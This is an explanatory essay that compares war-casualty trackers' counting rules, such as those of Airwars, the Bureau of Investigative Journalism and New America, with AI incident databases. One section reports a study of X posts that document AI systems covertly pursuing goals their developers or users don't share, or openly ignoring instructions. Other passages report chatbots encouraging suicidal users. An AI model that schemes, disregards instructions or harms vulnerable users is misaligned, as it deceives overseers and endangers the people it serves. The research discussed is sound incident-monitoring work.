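# Lessons from independent casualty monitors for tracking AI incidents

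## Who counts war deaths and who counts AI incidents

Casualty recording means documenting deaths and injuries in armed conflict by event or by person, with sources for each entry. Volunteers, journalists and researchers outside government do much of this work, compiling public lists of strikes and of the dead from news reports, social media posts and official papers. Since 2018, other small groups have kept lists of AI incidents, which are events in which an AI system appears to have contributed to harm. A tracker is an organisation that keeps a running public record of either kind. The founder of the best-known AI tracker modelled it on air-accident databases, but its editors work mostly from press coverage, as casualty recorders have done for more than twenty years.

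### Why outsiders began counting

The United States first used drones away from battlefields in 2002. Barack Obama authorised more than 470 strikes in Pakistan, Yemen, Libya and Somalia and for years declined to acknowledge the campaign, according to an Economist article that the Washington think tank New America excerpted in *The Queen and Her Drones* (2016). The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a newsroom in London, began investigating the strikes in 2010. Its reporters soon found that without official figures they would have to build their own datasets "from scratch", according to the Bureau's *About the Drones team*. The White House released some figures in June 2016, but by April 2019 President Trump had scrapped the reforms of Obama's last months, Airwars (2019) reported. Semafor has since reported that US Africa Command stopped giving reporters casualty estimates while it settled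 its policy.

Two members of Iraq Body Count told the blog Musings on Iraq (2013) that the idea for the project dated from late 2002, before the invasion, and that they wanted civilian deaths in the war to "stay firmly in public view". The project borrowed its method from Marc Herold, a professor at the University of New Hampshire. He had devised it in October 2001 to follow civilian deaths in Afghanistan, according to The Nation's *The Iraq Body Count*, and he became a consultant to the project.

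There is no general public register of AI harms. The EU's AI Act obliges some companies to report serious incidents, but *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the reports go to different authorities, none of which has a mandate to pool or publish them. California's frontier AI law and, from 2027, New York's RAISE Act bind only a handful of developers and do not require public disclosure either. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found no AI reporting scheme operating on a wide scale. Military secrecy differs in that a government knows when it has fired a missile, whereas for many AI harms probably nobody, including the developer, has a count to withhold.

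### The casualty trackers

Volunteers from Britain and the United States founded Iraq Body Count (IBC) in January 2003. Its main database covers violent civilian deaths since the invasion, and IBC stresses that its figures are documented deaths, not statistical estimates. The project has relied on small donations and the volunteers' own time and money. It is still active, but its *Recent Events* page for Iraq now carries a notice that it is "currently focused on Gaza". Tech for Palestine (2026) recorded IBC's release of an updated list of Gaza's dead on 5 July 2026.

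The Bureau published its Pakistan database in 2011, added Yemen and Somalia in 2012 and added Afghanistan in 2015. It counted everyone reported killed in a strike, including militants. In April 2019 it handed the daily monitoring of Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia to Airwars, whose director, Chris Woods, had founded the Bureau's drone project in 2010. The Bureau ended its own drone investigation in 2020. Airwars aims to record every allegation of civilian harm in the conflicts it follows. It now follows 12, from Gaza and Ukraine to US strikes on small boats in the Caribbean, and its *Casualty Recording* gives a running total of 12,550 incidents and 77,340 deaths. Airwars used its own method to reassess the strikes the Bureau had recorded, so it keeps the Bureau's original pages and datasets online separately as *The Covert Drone Wars Archive*.

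New America, then the New America Foundation, took up the subject because of a dispute over how many of those killed by strikes in Pakistan were civilians. Other writers' estimates ranged from 10 to 98 percent when Bergen and Tiedemann (2009) published the foundation's first analysis of the strikes, *Revenge of the Drones*. Bergen and Tiedemann relied on a fixed list of outlets that they judged reliable: large American newspapers, international agencies and broadcasters, and the leading Pakistani press. New America still maintains a count for Somalia, with charts current to 7 May 2026 when Small Wars Journal's *Somalia's Endless War* (2026) described it. New America's *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Military Strikes and Actions* (2026) counts 126 US operations there in 2025.

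The 10 percent figure came from Bill Roggio, editor of the Long War Journal, an American site that follows al Qaeda and the Taliban and belongs to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. Long War Journal's *Tracking the US air campaign in Pakistan* (2010) announced two standing pages, including one for senior militant leaders killed in the strikes. This suggests that much of the site's interest was in whether the campaign was working. The site was still covering US strikes in July 2026, in *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

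Two larger datasets cover armed conflict in general. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts deaths and has a series running from 1989 to 2025. Armed Conflict Location and Event Data (ACLED) sorts violent events by type, such as battles or violence against civilians. The EU's asylum agency (EUAA) uses both for Iraq. Its *Civilian casualties* uses UCDP data to report 234 events with 346 casualties in the year to August 2025, of which 46 were civilian deaths. Its *Security incidents* uses ACLED data to report 794 battles in its own reference period, but that figure doesn't measure deaths.

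### The AI trackers

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started the AI Incident Database (AIID) with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, and it has gathered reports since 2019. A non-profit, the Responsible AI Collaborative, now runs it. The database's stated purpose is to let developers learn from failures as airlines do, and it cites American aviation and road-crash records as forerunners. Its editors consider cybersecurity a closer parallel, because software there also causes both physical and intangible harm (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*).

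The aviation model has not worked well for AI incidents. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, accept the criticism that press articles rarely contain enough technical detail to prevent a repeat. Most AI incidents have no equivalent of the specialist teams that investigate air accidents. The AIID has tried to fill the gap by inviting developers and deployers to respond in public, but only 5.8 percent of incidents added since that effort began have a response. The database also depends on very few people. By 2026 it had received 5,866 submissions, 3,336 of them credited on its leaderboard to the lead editor, Daniel Atherton.

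The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies repository (AIAAIC) works in much the same way, with public submissions, editorial review and free access. Richards and colleagues described it in 2025 as actively maintained. The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is only partly an outsider, since the OECD is an organisation of governments, but it too depends on the press. A news intelligence platform supplies clusters of articles, and language models sort them into incidents, hazards (dangers that could plausibly lead to an incident) or neither. In 2026 Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in AIM, compared with 1,460 incidents in the AIID. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, names the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM as the only databases that try to capture public information about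 AI harms in general. The MIT AI Incident Tracker, part of the university's AI Risk Repository, classifies incidents already in the AIID by type of risk and severity of harm.

### Six steps from an event to an entry

Mengesha and colleagues describe an AI incident's path into a public database as a funnel with six filters: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope. The funnel also fits drone strikes, such as a CIA strike on a house in Shawal, in Pakistan's North Waziristan, in January 2015, which the Bureau logged as Ob359. One kind of AI incident that Mengesha and colleagues tried to count is a conversation in which a US user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm and a chatbot encourages them or fails to discourage them.

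Detection requires somebody to be in a position to notice the harm. Two missiles reportedly set the Shawal house on fire, and Pakistani media covered the strike. Airwars gives a toll of five to seven dead. But two al Qaeda hostages, the American Warren Weinstein and the Italian Giovanni Lo Porto, apparently died there without anyone outside knowing they were in the building. American officials "had no reason to believe either hostage was present", according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*. A chatbot conversation leaves no visible damage, the user may tell nobody about it, and only the company can search its logs. OpenAI has estimated that in a given week about 0.15 percent of its active users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Private and gradual harms tend to go undetected, as do victims whose presence at a strike nobody knew of.

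Next, someone has to connect the harm to its cause. The CIA neither confirms nor denies its own attacks in Somalia, and other foreign forces now operate there, so Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* has had a category for unknown international forces since August 2024. When the suspected cause is a chatbot, a relative or a doctor has to find the conversation and conclude that it contributed to the harm, which the company may dispute. A person denied credit because of a model's score may never learn that a model was involved.

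Someone has to make a record, and the record has to survive. Militants control many of the places where strikes happen and few reporters work there, so Long War Journal's *US airstrikes in the Long War* treats its casualty figures as estimates. In the Shawal case, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn did name one of the dead, Ustad Ahmed Farouq. A chatbot conversation is easier to document because a transcript exists from the first message, but the user or the company can delete it.

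The White House did not disclose the Shawal strike's hostage deaths for more than three months. On 23 April 2015 it announced that a January operation in the border region of Afghanistan and Pakistan had killed the hostages, and Obama took "full responsibility" on television, as the Wilson Center recorded. He also said that Farouq had died in the strike, which let the Bureau of Investigative Journalism match the name to Dawn's story and link the hostages to Ob359. The match is tentative, since the Bureau's *Pakistan* timeline says only that it "appears" to be the same Farouq. A presidential apology seems much less likely if the two hostages had been Pakistani labourers. The same bias exists in AI incident reporting, where Mengesha and colleagues expect English-speaking victims with money and a public voice to be over-represented. Chatbot conversations mostly become public when a family sues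 or a journalist obtains the messages. Others stay hidden because settlements are confidential or witnesses are afraid.

A tracker then has to capture the report. At the end of January 2015, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism put civilian deaths in Pakistan since 2004 at 416 to 959 (reprinted in Common Dreams, 2015). Three months later its range was 423 to 962, including two deaths for 2015 (Bureau of Investigative Journalism, 2015). At least five of the seven deaths added to the minimum must therefore have come from strikes in earlier years, so the Bureau was still capturing old events as well as the new disclosure. Most AIID contributors submit articles they happen to come across, although some run keyword searches or translate foreign coverage. AIID will probably miss an incident that appears only in a local paper in a language no contributor reads. A tracker can also capture reports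 of events that never happened. In 2011 and 2012, Iran's Press TV fabricated reports of dozens of US drone strikes in Somalia, with as many as 1,500 civilian deaths, and it took a Bureau investigation to expose them.

Finally, the event has to fit the tracker's definition. Ob359 qualified for the Bureau's dataset regardless of who died in it, but an archive of civilian harm wouldn't record a strike that killed only militants, and IBC excludes deaths from disease or hunger even when the war led to them. AI trackers define an incident in slightly different ways, and a bad chatbot answer that led to no known injury is a borderline case under all of their definitions.

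Losses compound from one filter to the next. If each of the six filters let through 70 percent of events, a made-up but plausible figure, about 12 percent would reach the database. For the chatbot conversations, the real share is far smaller. Mengesha and colleagues combined OpenAI's percentages with user numbers to estimate about 2.4 million such conversations in the United States in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. A search of the AIID found two matching incidents for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Of those 12, six concerned individual people, three were safety tests, and three were composite narratives, which are articles about a pattern rather than a single event.

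The estimate is rough. It applies ChatGPT's figures to every chatbot, and it is probably too high because its rate of bad answers comes from conversations that OpenAI had selected as challenging. Many of the conversations may also have led to no physical harm. But even if the estimate were a hundred times too high, there would still be 40,000 conversations, compared with six individual cases.

### Reports and records

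A report is one source document, such as a news article, a court filing or a video. A record is the tracker's own entry for an event, and it may rest on many reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Our methodology* describes the usual form of a record, a short narrative with a casualty count and all the sources behind it. The Bureau's record Ob359 lists a dozen references, from Pakistan Today to the Washington Post. Because news outlets repeat one another, these references are not all independent.

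The number of reports behind each record varies widely. When Richards and colleagues downloaded the AIID in March 2025, it held 962 incidents built from 4,743 reports, about five per incident, with a range of 1 to 58. Airwars has preserved 192,885 items of evidence, about 15 per incident. IBC tries to reconcile every distinct report of an event before it publishes a final entry. Coverage of a large attack can continue for weeks, so IBC's database runs well behind the news.

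AIM uses software to reconcile reports. It groups articles within a rolling four-day window, so a lawsuit that makes the news months after a death can enter as a new event. Mengesha and colleagues found 77 AIM entries for 2025 that matched their chatbot question. After they removed duplicates and composite narratives, three individual cases remained. A chart of the raw entries would have reflected press attention at least as much as harm.

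### Four approaches to counting from outside

Independent monitors and the researchers who use their work have settled on four broad approaches to these losses, which some organisations combine.

- Record every credible report: Airwars logs each allegation of civilian harm it can find, with the evidence attached, and assesses it in the open.
- Count only confirmed events: apart from a small number of provisional entries, Iraq Body Count admits a death only on the strength of at least two independent sources.
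- Estimate what is missing: researchers use surveys or the overlap between lists to work out how many deaths the records leave out, as Spagat (2024), in *The Violent Death Toll from the Iraq War*, did by setting six sample surveys beside IBC's count.
- Compel disclosure: lawmakers oblige those who hold the information to hand it over, and for AI CSET has proposed mandatory incident reports to an independent body.

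## The case for recording every credible report

Where few reporters can reach the scene, the only record of a strike may be one article in a local paper or a relative's post on Facebook. Airwars and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism based their methods on the view that a tracker should keep such a report, label it as weak and show its deaths as the upper end of a range. If they discarded it because it had no second source, and someone came forward two years later with a name or a piece of a missile, there would be no record to add that evidence to. Readers couldn't recover the discarded report either, whereas they can filter a full archive themselves if they want stricter evidence.

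Airwars has used the same argument against governments. The British minister David Lammy blamed an "opaque and contested information environment" for the UK's failure to make its own assessments of civilian harm in Gaza. CIPS's *Civilian Harm, Accountability, and the Battle for Truth* (2026), written from inside Airwars, replies that Airwars had identified more than 15,000 incidents of harm since October 2023 and had published over a thousand. So outsiders can assess civilian harm in a contested environment, though slowly, since Airwars had published fewer than one in ten of the incidents it had identified.

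An official denial is a poor reason to drop a report, as a strike in Afghanistan in late 2018 shows. The strike killed 12 members of one family, 11 of them children. The US military at first denied any strike in the area that day. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Making the US admit it bombed civilians* describes how reporters obtained a weapon fragment that they could trace to the US military. Officials then said they might have targeted the area but had harmed no civilians. After seeing more evidence, they conceded the strike and possible civilian casualties. Jess Purkiss, who led the project, said the team "got lucky" with the fragment and very often lacked the evidence to argue with a denial. Most disputed reports will therefore stay disputed, and a tracker has to decide what to do with them.

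### The Bureau's counting rules

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism relied mainly on the first press coverage of each strike, which it called "often far from conclusive" in *Drones* (2011). Its reporters tried to make up for that by drawing on international agencies and newspapers, the Pakistani, Yemeni and Somali press, evidence from lawsuits on behalf of victims, leaked US intelligence reports and diplomatic cables, and fieldwork by university researchers. They also ran three field investigations in Pakistan. They translated a Yemeni parliamentary commission's report on the December 2009 US airstrike on al-Majala, Yemen, and published in English the names of all 44 civilians killed, 22 of them children. Singh (2013), in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties*, noted that the Bureau used a wider range of sources than New America, which called victims civilians only when two or more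 outlets did.

The February 2013 revision of the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Covert US strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia* (2011) sets out the counting rules, which the final 2020 version keeps almost unchanged. A strike is one or more missiles fired at a single location within a short time. Missiles that land more than an hour or a couple of miles apart count as separate strikes. Each strike gets its own code.

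If only one source reports an event, and it might not have been a drone strike, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism adds a "C" to the event's code. The event appears in the timeline but not in the totals. The Bureau treated strikes in Afghanistan the same way if only unnamed or vague sources reported them.

When credible sources disagree about how many people died, the Bureau publishes a minimum and a maximum. If a toll rises because injured people die, or falls as rescuers clear the site, the updated figure replaces the old one instead of widening the range, which is meant to show only disagreement between sources.

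The Bureau has an extra rule for civilian deaths. Often only one outlet mentions civilians while the rest write of militants. If that outlet gives a specific number, the Bureau records the civilian deaths as 0-X, where X is the highest number reported. If the reporting only hints at civilians, the Bureau adds the line "Possible reported civilian casualties" to the timeline as a marker for later investigators, but doesn't change the count. The rules are not quite consistent about reports of dead "people" or "local tribesmen". One passage treats such words as a hint and another counts them as 0-X, perhaps depending on whether the report gave a number. The Bureau had reason to take these words seriously, because field researchers often found that the "tribesmen" in the first reports were civilians.

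Four invented strikes show how the rules work together.

| Strike | What the sources report | Total killed | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Three outlets: six dead, all militants | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | Several outlets: five to seven dead, including two children | 5–7 | 2 |
| 3 | All outlets: five dead. One local paper says four were civilians, the others say all were militants | 5 | 0–4 |
| 4 | One source only, and possibly not a drone strike: three dead | listed, not counted | listed, not counted |
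| Sum | | 16–18 | 2–6 |

Without the local paper's report on strike 3, the civilian count would be exactly two. The report raises the maximum to six and leaves the minimum at two. The minimum will also rise to six if a field investigation later identifies the four as civilians, and the maximum will fall back to two if the paper withdraws the story. The total killed stays the same because nobody disputes that five people died.

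The Bureau's charts always used the minimum. Until the investigation was finished, a reader who looked only at the charts would have seen two civilian deaths, about as many as a much stricter tracker would have shown. The contested deaths were in the data, but readers had to look for them.

The Bureau's published rules include a three-source test only for Yemen, where several air forces were active. The Bureau called a drone strike there "confirmed" if a US source or a named senior Yemeni source acknowledged it, or if three different types of local source, such as officials, tribal sources and eyewitnesses, all blamed a drone. It called all the others "possible" drone strikes and kept them in the dataset. Later accounts sometimes make the method sound stricter than this. In its retrospective on the project, for example, the Bureau wrote that each strike needed at least three sources.

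The ranges become very wide when they are added up over hundreds of strikes. Singh calculated that the Bureau's figures for Pakistan in July 2013 were compatible with civilians making up anywhere from 12 to 35 percent of the dead. The 35 percent comes from pairing the highest civilian count with the lowest total, which is unlikely to be the true combination. The range accurately reflects the uncertainty in the sources, but it also lets critics of the strikes quote the 35 percent and supporters quote the 12. In the Bureau's favour, when Columbia Law School recounted one year of strikes from the trackers' own sources, its result was closer to the Bureau's than to any other tracker's.

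### Airwars' grades for allegations

Airwars also publishes ranges, and it grades each allegation as a whole. Airwars' *Methodology* defines the grades, and its *Tracking and researching attacks at sea in the US, Israel, Iran war* (2026) confirms that the organisation was still using them in June 2026. The table gives the definition of each grade and the number of records under it in Airwars' *Civilian Casualty Archive*. A belligerent is a party to the fighting.

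| Grade | When Airwars gives it | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | A specific belligerent has accepted responsibility for the deaths or injuries | 423 |
| Fair | Two or more credible sources report the harm, and a belligerent was likely or certainly active nearby that day | 6,421 |
| Weak | Only one source so far, though often with victims' details or images | 1,662 |
| Contested | Sources make competing claims about who was responsible | 4,203 |
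| Discounted | The dead were combatants, another party was probably responsible, or there were probably no civilian casualties | 280 |

A sixth category, "No civilian harm reported", lets Airwars log US counter-terrorism strikes whether or not anyone has alleged civilian harm.

The "confirmed" grade reflects what governments admit, so a strike with video, names and a dozen witnesses stays at "fair" as long as the military responsible says nothing. About 3 percent of the graded records are confirmed, so an archive limited to official admissions would leave out nearly all of them. Excluding the weak and contested records would remove 45 percent, even though in many contested cases the dispute is over who fired, not whether anyone died.

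Airwars has had to adapt the grades to local reporting. Airwars' *Methodology note* (2023) for Gaza explains that sources there rarely name Israeli forces because readers assume they are responsible. An incident can therefore be "fair" if two sources report the harm and only one names a belligerent. To show how well sources support the attribution, a separate label for the strike records whether a belligerent declared it, at least two sources attributed it, sources disagreed, or only one source made the claim. In 2026, Airwars also assessed harm and attribution separately for attacks on ships. If no source says who hit a ship, the strike is "contested", the harm is "fair", and the record lists Iran, Israel and the United States as possible belligerents.

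In Gaza, Airwars assumes that a victim was a civilian unless a source says otherwise. When sources disagree, the minimum count is zero for civilians and for fighters, which extends the Bureau's rule to both groups. This treats both sides of a dispute alike, but the starting assumption still determines how a victim is counted when no source says whether they were a civilian or a fighter.

Airwars also includes sources whatever their politics, as long as what they report is tied to a particular incident. It weighs each report by how close the source was to the event and how much detail it gives. Airwars' *Documenting patterns of harm in Kharkiv* (2023) applies this approach to Ukraine, where Airwars keeps weak reports from Russian-occupied areas because details may emerge later. The same note suggests how much careful verification can miss. By early May 2023 the UN had confirmed about 8,800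 civilian deaths across Ukraine, but Ukrainian war prosecutors thought the real toll might be ten times higher.

All this takes time. Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026) distinguishes "researched" incidents, for which staff have gathered and archived the sources, from "assessed" ones, which have a casualty range, an attribution and at least three rounds of review. Only assessed incidents go into the public archive with a full count. Since May 2026 Airwars has let trusted users see the sources for researched incidents before they are assessed, provided they don't share the sources publicly.

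### How the AI Incident Database words an allegation

According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), the AIID similarly records publicly documented allegations of harm or near harm and "does not independently adjudicate every factual claim". An event that passes the inclusion test needs only one adequate source.

They rank the sources an editor should use for a new record. Public documents that directly establish the event come first, such as court filings, regulators' notices, recall reports and companies' own disclosures. Independent reporting with clear sourcing comes next, followed by local or specialist outlets with facts found nowhere else. A first-hand social media post ranks last, for cases where it is the only direct evidence and an editor can preserve or corroborate it. Editors should avoid articles that rewrite other coverage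 without adding reporting, and screenshots that nobody can trace.

A highly ranked source is not necessarily honest. Atherton and McGregor warn that an institution's own document can be authoritative about what the institution did and still be "self-protective about responsibility". They think the strongest records combine such documents with journalism. When better sources appear, editors add them and keep the earlier ones.

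The guide also sets the wording for each state of the evidence. Suppose a family sues a chatbot company over a death. While the suit is pending, the record should describe the chatbot as having "allegedly" or "reportedly" contributed. If the company admits the conversation took place but denies that it caused the death, the record can present the conversation as fact but must present the cause as an allegation. If a court or regulator formally finds a violation, the record includes the finding and, where useful, who made it. If the company settles without admitting anything, the wrongdoing remains alleged. Many companies would rather settle than go to trial, so the word "allegedly" will probably stay in a lot of these records permanently.

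This is more careful than most news coverage, but it's harder to use than Airwars' grades because the incident form has no field for the strength of the evidence. Users of the database can count the reports behind each incident or search for the word "allegedly", but neither is a good substitute. Ten articles may all repeat one lawsuit, while an incident with a single report may rest on a judge's ruling.

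### Looking for incidents outside the news

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers or users don't share. They wanted a source of incidents that doesn't depend on news editors' interest. They argued that news-based databases favour novel, emotional or deadly stories and can take days or months to add a case, and so miss many technical incidents.

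They collected reports from X, where users post evidence of AI systems behaving badly. They searched for posts that combined AI terms with ones related to scheming, and kept only those with an image or a link to a shared chat. A shared link gives a long exchange that, according to the paper, a user cannot doctor. Screenshots can be doctored, but they can also capture coding agents and other tools that work outside a chat window, and they often come with the user's explanation of what went wrong.

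Collected posts that passed pre-screening counted as incident reports that "may or may not be credible". The next stage scored each report out of nine. A report needed at least five points to become an incident, and the researchers merged reports of the same event. They found 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026 in more than 183,420 transcripts, or about one for every 260. Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold from the first month to the last, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

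The 698 are "scheming-related" incidents, a category that includes possible precursors such as an agent that openly ignores an instruction. The method also replaces the press's bias with another. Shaffer Shane and colleagues chose X partly because many of its users work with AI or care about AI safety, and such people are much more likely than a typical customer to notice and post odd behaviour. The method still adds to the record, because hardly any of these cases would have produced a news article. Unlike Airwars, which keeps weak allegations in its archive with a label, it leaves posts that score four points out of the count.

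### Press TV's invented strikes

The main objection to recording every credible report is that people invent and inflate reports, and a tracker with a low threshold will pass their claims on. The Bureau encountered this problem on a large scale in its second year of work on drones.

On 15 September 2011, the Iranian broadcaster Press TV reported that US drones had killed nine women and children outside the Somali town of Kismayo. By the start of December it had reported 56 strikes and more than 1,370 deaths, and described 383 of the dead as civilians. The claims were somewhat plausible at first glance. The first known lethal US drone strike in Somalia had taken place on 23 June, a few more seem to have followed, and the Pentagon didn't comment on any of them.

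Woods and Slater (2011) checked the reports for the Bureau. At least four were identical except for the place and the number of casualties. Press TV had never shown a photograph or video, and it named sources in only four of the 56 reports. The reporters couldn't trace two "Somali military officials" and an "eyewitness" whom the broadcaster had quoted, even after asking the Somali government and Press TV's headquarters for help. Nobody they asked at the UN, the African Union's mission, aid groups or news organisations in Somalia could confirm a strike. Tony Burns of the Somali charity SAACID said that the casualty figures were "simply not possible". US officials also called the reports false, but this is weaker evidence because they denied or ignored real strikes too. A senior producer at Press TV had "nothing to add".

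By then other outlets had repeated the claims, including the Daily Nation, one of East Africa's largest newspapers. A rule requiring two outlets would have admitted some of the strikes. Corroboration requires a second original source, somebody who learned of the event without relying on Press TV, and the Bureau found none for these strikes.

The Bureau moved Press TV's claims to a separate page and left them out of its casualty counts. According to openDemocracy, it also discounted the broadcaster in a study of one month in Afghanistan, which found 34 reported air strikes. Half of the strikes had one source. For several others, the only corroboration came from Press TV, and once the Bureau excluded Press TV, 60 percent of the strikes effectively had a single source.

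Woods (2011) argued that the fabrications mostly hurt people trying to hold the United States to account, because each false claim made it harder to see the evidence for real strikes. He acknowledged that many people were dying violently in Somalia, and that some or even most of the deaths in Press TV's reports may have been real, but the Bureau had found no sign that American drones caused them.

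### What grades and retractions leave unsolved

Airwars can reply that its method already accounts for fabricated reports. It would grade a fabricated strike with one source as "weak" and list the source for anyone to check. If somebody disproved the strike, Airwars would mark the record "discounted" and keep it public. The archive's 280 discounted records are retractions of this kind. The Press TV case even offers some support for collecting doubtful reports, because the copied text only became obvious when somebody compared the reports, and a tracker that had discarded each one on arrival could not have done that.

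But Press TV was careless. A broadcaster that varied its wording and didn't name officials would have been much harder to catch, because the only evidence left against its reports would have been that nobody could confirm the strikes. Where access is poor, many real strikes can't be confirmed either. Poor access therefore strengthens the argument for keeping weak reports, but it also makes false ones harder to disprove.

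Deciding which reports are "credible" also requires a judgement about whom to believe. The Bureau excluded casualty figures from one Pakistani newspaper, the Pakistan Observer, as not credible "at present", and its published rules don't explain why. Airwars avoids blanket exclusions by accepting sources of every affiliation, but this lets propagandists influence how incidents are graded. Under its Kharkiv rules, an incident is "fair" when all sources blame the same side and "contested" when they don't, so one Russian outlet that blames Ukraine could lower the grade of a well-documented Russian strike. False denials are at least as easy to produce as false reports of strikes, and nearly a third of Airwars' graded records are contested.

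AI trackers face a version of this problem when people dispute whether the evidence itself is authentic. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to attribute any finding that a video is AI-generated if someone contests it, and caution that a detection tool's output may not be enough to state the finding as fact. Attribution keeps the wording accurate, but someone still has to find out whether the video is real, and the AIID has no field investigators.

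People also tend to drop the label when they quote a number. Airwars's summary of the Press TV affair gives an alleged toll of as many as 1,500 civilians, whereas Woods and Slater had reported 383 civilians among more than 1,370 dead. The claims continued into 2012, so both figures could be right, but it seems more likely that somebody mistook a total for all deaths for a total for civilians. Airwars keeps those two categories separate in every record it publishes, and journalists who quote its totals have much less reason to be careful.

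## The case for counting only confirmed events

A tracker can avoid the problem of dropped labels by publishing only events that pass a test. Iraq Body Count does this with its two-source rule, New America did it for drone strikes in Pakistan, and the UN's human rights offices do it in several wars. The tests vary a lot, but each tracker sets its test in advance and keeps deaths that fail it out of the total, even if its editors believe they happened.

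Other people can repeat a count that includes only confirmed events. Singh described New America's method as "entirely predictable, replicable". Two people working independently from the same articles should get about the same numbers, and a critic can point to the specific article or rule they dispute. The academic blog Duck of Minerva called New America's estimate "systematic, if conservative".

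Fixed tests also make it harder for propaganda to enter the count. Neither Press TV nor the East African newspaper that repeated its invented strikes was on New America's list of outlets, so a count under those rules would have ignored both without an investigation. If the test stays the same, a rise from one year to the next can't come from editors accepting weaker evidence, though it can still come from heavier press coverage. For someone who wants to know whether the people carrying out strikes are becoming more careful, that consistency may matter more than an accurate total.

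### New America's rules

New America counted only deaths reported by outlets on its list. In 2013 these were the Associated Press, Reuters and Agence France-Presse (AFP); the Pakistani newspapers Dawn, the Express Tribune, The News and the Daily Times; the broadcasters Geo TV, Al Jazeera, CNN and the BBC; and the New York Times, Washington Post, LA Times, Guardian and Telegraph. Researchers then put the dead into three categories, which Singh quotes in full:

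- Militant: at least two reports call the dead militants, and the others use a neutral word such as "people".
- Civilian: at least two outlets explicitly mention civilians, women or children.
- Unknown: one outlet mentions civilians but most do not, or the reports contradict one another too much for a judgement.

If an outlet says that "some" of the dead were civilians, and no outlet gives a number, New America counts one third of the victims in that report as civilians or unknowns.

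Suppose missiles destroy a house and every outlet agrees that nine people died. The record would change as follows while the reports came in.

| New report | Militant | Civilian | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters and AFP: nine militants. CNN: nine "people" | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Dawn: "some" of the nine were civilians | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Geo TV: "some" of the nine were women and children | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Dawn, in a later story: four were civilians | 5 | 4 | 0 |
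| A Peshawar weekly that isn't on the list: the names of six civilians | 5 | 4 | 0 |

In the table, the two-outlet test decides whether the third goes under "civilian" or "unknown", but this is an assumption, because the published rule leaves the question open. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism would not have changed its count until Dawn gave a number, and would then have recorded 0–4 civilians.

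The one-third rule is arbitrary. "Some" could mean one person or seven, and New America would record three either way. The rule's merit is that everyone who applied it would also record three. The last row is more worrying, because the Peshawar weekly has the best evidence of anyone, yet that evidence makes no difference to the count.

Much of the doubt ends up in the "unknown" column. In July 2013 New America's totals for Pakistan were 258 to 307 civilians and 196 to 330 unknowns. New America counted none of the unknowns as civilians when it calculated its civilian rate of 8 to 15 percent. If all the unknowns were civilians, the civilian toll would be 454 to 637.

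New America didn't always follow its own rules either. A strike on 31 October 2011 killed two teenagers, Tariq Aziz and Waheed Khan, whom the BBC and Dawn both reported as civilians. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a report from Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law, found that nearly a year later New America still listed only three to four dead militants. It also found that Peter Bergen, one of New America's directors, and the analyst Jennifer Rowland had put the civilian share of 2011 deaths at 7 percent in March 2012, 5.5 percent in June and 6 percent in July, without explaining the changes. By July 2013 the 2011 figure was 9 to 17 percent. Revising an old figure is reasonable when evidence arrives late, but it weakens the claim that years are comparable, because recent years have had less time for corrections.

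### The Long War Journal's single figure

The Long War Journal worked without published rules. It sorted the dead into militants and civilians and gave a single figure for each instead of a range. Singh could find only one sentence on how it counted civilians, which said roughly that adding up the civilian deaths in media accounts gives a rough estimate. Its editor, Bill Roggio, had told a reporter that he counted the dead as civilians only when somebody identified them as civilians. He counted everyone else as Taliban or al Qaeda, the reverse of Airwars' starting assumption in Gaza. By July 2013, the Journal had counted 153 civilians and 2,526 militants killed since 2006, so civilians made up just under 6 percent of the dead.

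Editorial judgement has some value, because an editor who knows a region can reject a story that two careless outlets have printed. The Long War Journal also questioned what officials told it. Its *Low civilian casualties in US air campaign in Pakistan* (2009) reports an American official's figure of about 20 civilian deaths in more than 80 strikes, then rejects it because some strikes had hit compounds where families lived. The journal's figures were not always the lowest, either. For Yemen, Singh later listed 84 civilian deaths from the Long War Journal and 64 to 66 from New America.

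But outsiders can't check the 84 or the 153. The journal published running charts and blog posts on new strikes, but no dataset showing how it had classified the dead in each strike. So readers couldn't tell whether the editors had revisited an old strike after new evidence came out, or had seen the evidence and disbelieved it.

### Two outlets, one official

New America's two-outlet test has a serious flaw because both outlets may have got their story from the same official. The Pakistani army kept almost all outside journalists out of North Waziristan, where most of them would have needed to go. They relied on local reporters, who worked under threat from the army and the militants, and on officials who refused to give their names. Newspapers also reprinted agency stories. In 2012 both Dawn and the Express Tribune ran AFP stories about strikes, so one official's call to AFP could produce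 reports from three listed outlets.

In July 2012 Bergen and Rowland wrote for CNN that New America's data showed no civilian deaths from strikes in Pakistan so far that year. Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law checked the claim by opening every link behind the 27 strikes in the data. Excluding broken links and duplicates, they found 86 articles from 13 news organisations. In 74 percent of the articles, anonymous officials were the only source for the number of militants killed. For 16 of the 27 strikes, no article had any other source for that number.

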